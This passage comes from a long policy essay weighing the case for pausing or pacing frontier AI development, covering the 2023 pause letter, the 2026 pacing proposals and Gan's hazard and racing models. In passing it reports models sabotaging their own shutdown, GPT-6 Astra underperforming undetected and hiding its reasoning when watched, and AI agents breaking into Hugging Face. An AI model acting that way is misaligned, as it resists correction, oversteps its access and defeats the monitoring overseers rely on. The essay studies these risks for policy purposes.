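- A permanent ban is likely to fail if the deaths of hundreds of millions of people who might have lived count as a catastrophe.

The signatories met this test by insisting that the pause include all the key developers. The Future of Life Institute also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which is another reason to think the pause would not have caused the harm it was meant to prevent. Efficiency is a harder test for the letter. If developers could get the same protection by training new models under strict control and delaying only their release, Steel's rule would favour that over a halt to training.

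Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) still supports precaution, but under two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for the option of preventing it later. When the worst outcome is a catastrophe, they should take special precautions against it. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes the first principle as paying a premium to freeze things as they are while new information comes in.

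Sunstein's approach turns quasi-option value into a rule for governments. Treating caution as an insurance premium is useful because people weigh a policy's price against its cover and turn down one that costs too much. A regulator following Sunstein can therefore decline to delay GPT-2, because the protection gained from delay is worth almost nothing.

AI only partly meets his conditions. Regulators lack reliable figures, and loss of control would be irreversible. But a halt to large training runs doesn't stop chipmakers from producing faster chips or researchers from finding more efficient methods, so developers may be able to make a larger jump than before when the pause ends.

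### Caution without an end

The third objection is that nobody who makes the argument says when to stop being cautious. After any pause, people can apply the same seven steps to the next model. The letter's "at least 6 months" is a minimum, and the Future of Life Institute admitted that the work it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer". If people had still not been confident after six months, the letter's general condition would have required them to keep waiting.

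The letter is also unclear about how much confidence in safety it requires. Its standard is "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction. But the supporting footnote cites principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which say that AI systems must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". That is a much lower bar. A car can pose a reasonable risk even though nobody could show beyond a reasonable doubt that it will never kill its driver.

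In September 2025 the institute published a second statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and has about 134,000 signatures. It sets two conditions for lifting the ban: a broad scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. This is better than the 2023 wording because it identifies who has to be convinced. But it doesn't specify which findings should convince them, and a scientist who thinks no experiment on weaker systems could be conclusive might never join the consensus.

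Turner and Hartzell describe a related difficulty about how much evidence of danger should trigger precautions. If the slightest sign is enough, nearly everything calls for precautions. If the precautionary principle requires solid evidence, it no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. They conclude that making the principle precise makes it less plausible.

*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* makes a similar argument formally. Unless a precautionary principle exempts small risks, even a tiny increase in the risk of catastrophe could outweigh any benefit. But the paper also proves that principles with such exemptions violate conditions that a good rule for risky choices should meet. Ignoring small increases is a problem because they add up. If each new generation of AI carries a 0.1% risk and people disregard anything that small, a hundred generations carry a risk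 of nearly 10%.

One way to avoid this problem is to drop the cut-offs and weigh each risk by its probability and size. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, recommends this because a heavy burden of proof on either side leads to extreme conclusions. He thinks a great deal of caution is still justified for new technologies that could transform the world. Someone who wants more caution than plain averages give can count bad outcomes more heavily. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends precaution on this basis and notes that it makes sense even when people know the exact probabilities. In the earlier example without learning, where the gain is 10 and the loss is 100, counting losses double lowers the acceptable risk from about 9% to about 5%.

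Caution can end in practice if people decide beforehand what would end it. In the early 1970s, biologists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they feared creating dangerous microbes. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed to prohibit certain experiments and wrote safety rules for the rest. The research then resumed. The Future of Life Institute cites this as a precedent. It is a better one than some of those in the letter itself, which include human cloning and eugenics, because few people want eugenics to resume.

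For AI, a developer could commit to going ahead if a new model never sabotages its own shutdown in 3,000 varied trials. A model that does so 0.1% of the time would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time, so passing would be fairly strong evidence that the rate is lower than that. Equally strong evidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials. Since models may behave better when they recognise a test, the developer could also require its monitors to catch nearly all sabotage by copies of the model that testers have told to hide it.

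GPT-2 would have passed immediately, because it could only continue a piece of text. GPT-6 Astra would probably have failed the second part, because it could deliberately underperform without being detected. With a test like this, the argument no longer leads to the same decision for every model.

Such a test also needs a review date. If two years of research bring a model no closer to passing, people have learned that waiting isn't working, and step 6 no longer supports more delay of the same kind. They would then have to decide whether the danger is large enough to justify a ban on other grounds.

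### What five quiet generations can tell us

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first reason for calling the letter premature is that stronger models have done no significant harm. How much this should reassure us depends on what we thought before. Suppose that in 2023 someone gave even odds to two hypotheses: each new generation of models carries a 10% risk of disaster, or each carries a 0.1% risk. Five generations then pass without a disaster.

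If the risk is 10%, the chance of five quiet generations is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it is 0.1%, the chance is 0.999⁵, or 99.5%. The probability of the more dangerous hypothesis is now

0.59/(0.59 + 0.995) = 37%

The quiet years have been only mildly reassuring. The probability of the dangerous hypothesis was 50% before them, and the estimated risk from the next generation has fallen from about 5% to 3.8%. At this rate, it would take 29 quiet generations to bring the probability of the dangerous hypothesis below 5%.

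The record is much stronger evidence against more extreme pessimism. Someone who initially thought a 50% risk per generation and a 0.1% risk were equally likely should now give the 50% risk only a 3% probability. Anyone who expected GPT-4's immediate successors to be catastrophic was very probably wrong about the size of the danger.

These figures assume that the risk is the same in every generation, but it may appear only at high capability. Suppose that the 10% risk, if it exists, may begin only with the sixth generation, and that until then the risk is 0.1% on either hypothesis:

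| When the 10% risk would begin | Probability of the dangerous hypothesis after five quiet generations | Risk from the sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| With the first generation | 37% | 3.8% |
| With the first or the sixth, equally likely | 44% | 4.5% |
| With the sixth | 50% | 5% |

In the last row, the years without a disaster are not evidence either way. They don't make the dangerous hypothesis any more likely than it was, and if someone keeps moving the start of the danger to the next generation of models, no number of years without a disaster could count against their theory. The claim that danger starts late needs other support to be worth taking seriously, such as measurements of how close models are to defeating particular safeguards.

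A record also includes incidents short of disaster. Koh and Sanguanmoo's judgement dates from early June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If such an incident is 1.7 times as likely when the risk is 10% as when it is 0.1%, it cancels out the evidence from five quiet generations and returns the probability that the risk is 10% to 50%. If it is three times as likely, that probability rises to 64%. Nobody knows the true ratio, and since people discovered the break-in and responded to it, it is not obvious that the incident should raise the estimate much.

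Their second reason, that we have learned a great deal from scaling, is stronger. In March 2023, researchers could not have studied the models that Schlatter and colleagues later caught sabotaging a shutdown mechanism, because nobody had trained them. Six months spent studying GPT-4 would have revealed little about such behaviour. However, little would have been lost, because a six-month pause would have delayed these lessons by about six months rather than prevented them, just as step 5 says of AI's other benefits.

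Hindsight also can't show that the signatories made a bad decision. Even if each generation had carried a 10% risk of disaster, five generations would probably have passed without one. Critics who call the letter premature, rather than just unnecessary in retrospect, have to argue from what people knew in 2023 that the evidence of danger was thin or that a six-month pause would have brought little protection.

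### Delays the argument can still support

The catastrophe principle fails because of Manson's objection, and a demand for confidence with no stated test becomes a permanent ban, which conflicts with step 5. The weaker claim that an irreversible step should meet a higher standard is still defensible. Given the objections, though, it can justify a particular delay only if there is evidence of a specific way the system could do irreversible harm, someone uses the time for research or protection, the delay does less harm than it can be expected to prevent, and some result would end it.

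In 2019 nobody had evidence that GPT-2 could resist correction, so OpenAI had no serious reason to hold it back over loss of control. It had a modest reason to do so over misuse, because it couldn't recall the model once people had downloaded it. OpenAI used the nine months of its staged release to look for abuse, and published the full version when it found little.

The 2023 letter's case for a pause was weaker than its signatories thought but better than its critics allow. Much of the evidence about resistance was still theoretical, though the Future of Life Institute could point to a few worrying results, such as a test in which GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The signatories had a plan for using the time and asked for a delay short enough to do little harm, but they had no usable test for deciding when to end it.

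By late 2026 there was far more evidence than in 2023 that a model could do serious harm by overstepping its limits, including real break-ins. A six-month delay would therefore be easier to justify now, provided developers spend it on research into these failures and say beforehand which results would let them continue.

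## The 2026 pacing proposals: how much caution, and in what form?

By the summer of 2026, people at the companies building the most capable AI models were asking for a way to slow down. In June, Anthropic stated that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark.

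Step 7 of the argument for caution leaves open how much developers should slow down and how they should do it. The 2026 proposals give several answers.

### Paying for an option

The July letter says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. It says society might need "the option to buy time", but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. It therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, which might include inspectors who count chips and check what data centres are doing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz stresses that the letter asks governments to prepare, not to change the pace now. The 2023 letter,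 by contrast, asked for an immediate pause.

This is the third reading of caution, "keep the ability to stop". It means preparing to slow down without yet doing so, which can be better than slowing down now. Suppose there is a 20% chance that unrestrained development would cause a loss of 100. A slowdown would prevent that loss but cause a loss of 10, and building the tools for it would cause a loss of 1. Slowing down now loses 11 and saves 20 on average, for a net gain of 9. If people will find out in time whether the danger is real, they can build the tools now and slow down only if it is. They then lose 1 plus a 20% chance of losing 10, or 3 on average, and still save 20 on average, for a net gain of 17.

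Fist and Khan, writing for the Institute for Progress, a US policy group, make a similar case in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They think that slowing AI could forfeit large benefits, such as new cures, and that the risks may turn out to be overblown. They therefore recommend "low-regret" preparations, which would do little harm if they proved unnecessary. In the example, a false alarm wastes only the 1 spent on tools.

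The option works, and the figure of 17 in the example holds, only if the warning arrives before the loss, the tools still work by then, and someone uses them.

### Limits on capability, and what to measure

A slowdown that covers several companies needs a shared measure of progress. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people's abilities grow, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

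Altman and Brockman's reason goes beyond step 2 of the argument. They think that people who no longer understood a system could lose control of it, even if it were perfectly aligned. This could happen without the system resisting correction, because people would no longer know what to correct. The first limit would therefore depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports.

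The main metric would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Developers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

Kaplan, who is also Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December that this measure isn't enough. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. The second stage can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

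| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warned that the measure is easy to game. A developer close to the limit could do more reinforcement learning instead of improving text prediction, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize a score instead of doing what people want. Such a limit might therefore make models more dangerous without making them less capable.

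OpenAI's own history shows the same weakness. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. But Pachocki had anticipated part of the objection. According to Mint's *Explained*, he acknowledged, among other problems, that reasoning step by step makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, and that labs measure perplexity on different data. He proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements, so Kaplan's reply counts against a limit based on perplexity alone, not against agreed limits in general. Kaplan's own suggestions include testing directly whether models can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, and waiting before using a new model to build its successor.

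Capability limits use capability as a proxy for danger, which step 3 gives reason to doubt. Kaplan's data suggest that larger models behave more safely. Anthropic's automated misalignment score falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its smallest recent model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates this trend, and the score doesn't measure how much damage a failure could do. Testing whether people can still monitor a model avoids some of this problem, because people can't correct a failure they can't see, whether capability makes models safer or more dangerous overall.

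### Slower, or stopped?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers should slow down but not halt. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend it on making models safe. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, so developers could learn little from them about systems that can. Current models do fail in instructive ways, which makes time spent studying them more useful.

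In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons against stopping altogether: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes capability restraint as the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. He thinks safety depends on this, as well as on progress in safety research and the ability to evaluate risk. He hopes that AI systems will become useful enough to speed up safety research before they become able to overpower people. If they do, restraint is most valuable for extending the period between these two points. Halting before that period would give up the systems' help with research, and halting after it might be too late. This favours a controlled slowdown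 over an immediate halt, but only if people can tell when they are in that period.

Lifland (2026) disagrees with Amodei in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policies for it. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, not one or two. Both men accept that delay helps and that it has drawbacks. They disagree mainly about how much a year of research improves safety and whether the United States can get enough time without China's cooperation.

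Amodei's main proposal for limiting speed is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days at first, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version voluntarily. Lifland estimates how much delay each would cause if developers applied it throughout the coming period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
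|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are middle estimates from a model with wide uncertainty. Anthropic also postponed a pretraining run by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The initial waiting period would therefore provide less than half of the shorter delay that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk, unless a government agency lengthened it or other measures added further delay.

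### A ceiling on danger and a deadline on delay

Whether five months or five years is enough depends on how quickly research improves protection. Gan makes this explicit in a model of pacing that considers two promises a government might make. One is a ceiling on the monthly hazard of an irreversible loss of control. The other is a deadline for reaching each level of capability, so that a rival can't overtake.

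The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. During this period, a lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard at any moment is

[h + k × v] × e^(−S)

where:

- h is the hazard from having the current model (state hazard). It builds up for every month the model exists.
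- k × v is the hazard from advancing to a stronger model (step hazard). Here v is the speed at which capability is rising, and k is the danger per unit of capability gained.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to it halves both kinds of hazard.

A pause sets v to zero, which removes step hazard while it lasts. State hazard remains, because the existing model is still running and can still fail. A slowdown reduces total step hazard only if research has added protection, because the lab still takes the same steps. The lab also spends longer with each intermediate model, which prolongs exposure to state hazard. In one version of Gan's scenario, the lab cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 7.7% and finishes a year late. If safety research produced no knowledge, this slowdown would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

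Waiting lowers the total risk when the knowledge gained reduces later danger by more than the wait adds. Gan measures both in cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard over time. At the start of the full-speed scenario, the remaining cumulative hazard is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month of ordinary safety research removes about 8.3% of all later hazard, so waiting a month removes roughly 0.12. It adds only about 0.002, because the first model isn't very dangerous. By month 16, waiting adds more hazard than it removes, because the current model is dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

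Pausing early is therefore best in this scenario, but a later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings lose their value. If research is three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a year's pause moves to about month nine, which is closer to Bostrom's plan of pausing only once the capability exists.

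### Why the promise needs a lower bound

In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows another 12, for a total of 30. The ceiling on hazard is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 a month for each of three companies. If the lab had no safety knowledge, merely having the final model would carry 57 times the permitted hazard, so the lab has to halve that hazard almost six times to meet the ceiling.

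If the lab used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months, which fits within 30 months. But if research were half as productive, the task would take more than 34 months, and no schedule could keep both promises. The lowest productivity at which both might be possible is 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the value Gan assumes. A government that can't rule out a lower value has to give up one of the promises.

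This shows only what is necessary, since a lab that spends everything on safety never finishes the more capable model. Gan therefore constructs a policy that does both:

1. For 12 months, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research.
2. It then follows the original development path, exactly a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so capability research needs only an eighth of it at the restart instead of half.
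3. Everything left over goes into more safety research until development is complete.

Both promises hold under this policy if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether they would hold under another policy. At 0.69, the risk of catastrophe under this policy is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed under the original productivity assumption. The policy gives up 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

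The 13% loss over five years includes 30 months in which customers would get nothing. The loss is this small only because services become much more valuable towards the end, when AI is more capable and computing power is plentiful. A lab that sold nothing for that long would also need someone else to pay for its chips. If the government could rule out productivity below the assumed value, a gentler policy would be enough, with 7.5 months of concentrated safety research and a loss of 4.1% over five years. At that productivity, it would also leave about an 8% risk.

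The second stage depends on restraint too. If the lab went back to using half of its larger stock of computing power for capability research, it would advance faster than it did before the pause. In Gan's model, advancing faster can reduce risk by shortening the time spent with each dangerous AI system. But if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, faster progress after the pause could increase risk.

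A ceiling on the monthly hazard does not by itself guarantee a low total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The policy's total risk is much lower because its hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A government that wanted to guarantee a low total risk would have to limit the total directly.

### The same rule with other numbers

Gan's headline figures all come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements: the 18 months, the 75%, the year before a rival catches up, and the effect of regulation used to fit the productivity of research. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the risk. A forecasting group put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and AI researchers gave median estimates of 5–10% in surveys.

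If we scale every hazard and the ceiling down together, Gan's policy and its cost stay the same, but the benefit shrinks:

| Risk at full speed | Risk under the policy | Five-year services given up |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8% | 13% |
| 25% | about 2% | 13% |
| 10% | about 0.6% | 13% |
| 5% | about 0.3% | 13% |

In the first row, people give up 13% of services to reduce the risk by about 67 percentage points. In the last row, they give up the same share to reduce it by less than five points. Someone who considers loss of control bad enough would accept either trade, even though the second reduces the risk far less.

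If the ceiling stays where it was, even the length of the delay depends on the risk at full speed. When that risk is 75%, a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling finishes a year late. If the risk is only 5%, the lab's hazard peaks at about 0.044 a month, which is below the ceiling, so it doesn't need to slow down.

In every row, each effect has the same direction and the loss is equally permanent. Those two facts can justify some caution, such as preparing to slow down or studying a new model before using it widely, but the case for a year's delay depends on the numbers. Measuring the effect of safety research would be especially useful, because Gan's promise becomes less burdensome as the lowest credible estimate rises.

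### Rivals who keep going

Suppose each of three labs can speed up its work. Each lab that does adds 3 to the expected harm, spread equally among the three, and gains a competitive advantage worth 2 at the others' expense. A lab that speeds up bears only 1 of the harm it adds and gains 2, so all three speed up. Their advantages cancel out, and each lab bears 3 in harm. They would all have done better if all had held back, but no lab does better by holding back alone.

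The signatories of the July letter acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down by itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Gan (2026) quantifies the problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using the same scenario. Three competing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe, but under a common rule they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. The rule serves the labs' joint interests without counting harm to anyone else, so even selfish labs would choose it if they could bind one another.

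In a fast-growing industry, even a slowdown can require cutting the share of resources devoted to capability to almost nothing. By Gan's formula, a lab taking the slower pace of 69 months would have to cut capability research from half of its computing power to less than a thousandth. It would still make progress only because its total computing power keeps doubling every six months.

If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and risk falls much less than if every lab adopted it. Requiring every lab to put 25% of its computing power into safety, without limiting speed, also achieves less, lowering the risk only to 53.6%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. They agreed to safety controls and audits but not to a speed limit, so in the model they have as much reason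 to race as before. The size of these effects is uncertain because Gan set the intensity of competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research.

Governments face the same problem. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown to keep the US lead over China, and that Beijing called the proposals "fearmongering". *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that a leading country has some room to slow down alone. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely, because about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

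The leader could still make the world less safe by slowing down at the wrong time. In Gan's scenario, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own AI but raises the global risk if the follower keeps racing, because it slows the leader late, when the follower can catch up by building very capable systems of its own. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly and avoids this problem. In this scenario, whether caution makes the world safer depends on its form as well as its amount.

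### Options that expire

An agreement between countries might solve the problem of rivals, but it can become harder to enforce over time. If both countries stop improving their AI but keep buying chips, a follower that restarts in secret can use all the chips it has added since the pause began. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it restarted as soon as the pause began, but only 5.7 months if it restarted two years later. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond as the pause goes on.

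A shorter response time requires closer monitoring, which eventually costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In the example, this happens once the response time drops below 6.9 months, about 19 months into the pause. If both countries also do verified safety research, the agreement can last for about 25 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents it from holding even at the start. One detailed plan from the AI Futures Project involves a five-year pause, which would need considerably better conditions than any of these. The exact dates depend on assumptions about national interests, but any pause on capability that lets chips accumulate becomes easier to break over time.

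Waiting to exercise the option carries a different risk, that AI systems may become harder to monitor and stop as they advance. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading the reasoning. IT之家 reports a similar finding from Kaplan, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control the content of its written reasoning better than earlier models could.

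These results weaken the warning that a decision to stop would depend on, though they don't show that anyone has lost the power to stop. Some parts of the option to stop might also last longer than others. A government that can locate the chips needed for the next large training run could prevent that run even if current models were hard to monitor. Withdrawing a model that many businesses depend on would be harder, and stopping one that had copied itself to unmonitored computers would be hardest. The July letter's tools would therefore protect more if they existed before such systems did.

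### Whether anyone would use the option

In the first example, building the tools and waiting was worth 17, compared with 9 for slowing down at once. That assumed people would always slow down if the danger was real. If there is only a 50% chance that they notice it in time and act, building the tools and waiting is worth 8, so slowing down at once is better. The two choices are worth the same when that chance is about 56%. Below about 6%, the tools don't justify even the small effort of building them.

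OpenAI paused its most advanced training after the incidents of 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so a company can stop even when stopping puts it at a disadvantage. Altman and Brockman said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". But the pauses lasted only weeks, the decision not to release applied to one model, and OpenAI was soon developing and releasing others.

Rodriguez reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI's safety framework, as revised in 2025, also allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic has also loosened its commitments. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a critic's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy drops the company's promise to slow or stop unilaterally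 if it can't show that the risks are acceptable. Gan's racing model helps explain both changes, because a lab that expects its rivals to continue has little to gain from a promise that binds only itself.

A company would also have to decide whether to stop at a time when the model that worries its safety staff may be the one its customers want most, and when evidence of danger is likely to be incomplete. Someone can always recommend another test before a pause, and development continues if nobody reaches a decision.

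Altman and Brockman's proposal reverses that default. Once developers have agreed on a limit, they may not pass it until they have shown that their safeguards are adequate, so they stay within it if no decision is made. This makes the option more likely to be used, but a badly chosen limit could hold back a safe model for a long time. Amodei's embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of employees, could check whether companies meet the agreed conditions. They could not make a company stop without the backing of a government or a binding agreement, and in Gan's model a pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab.
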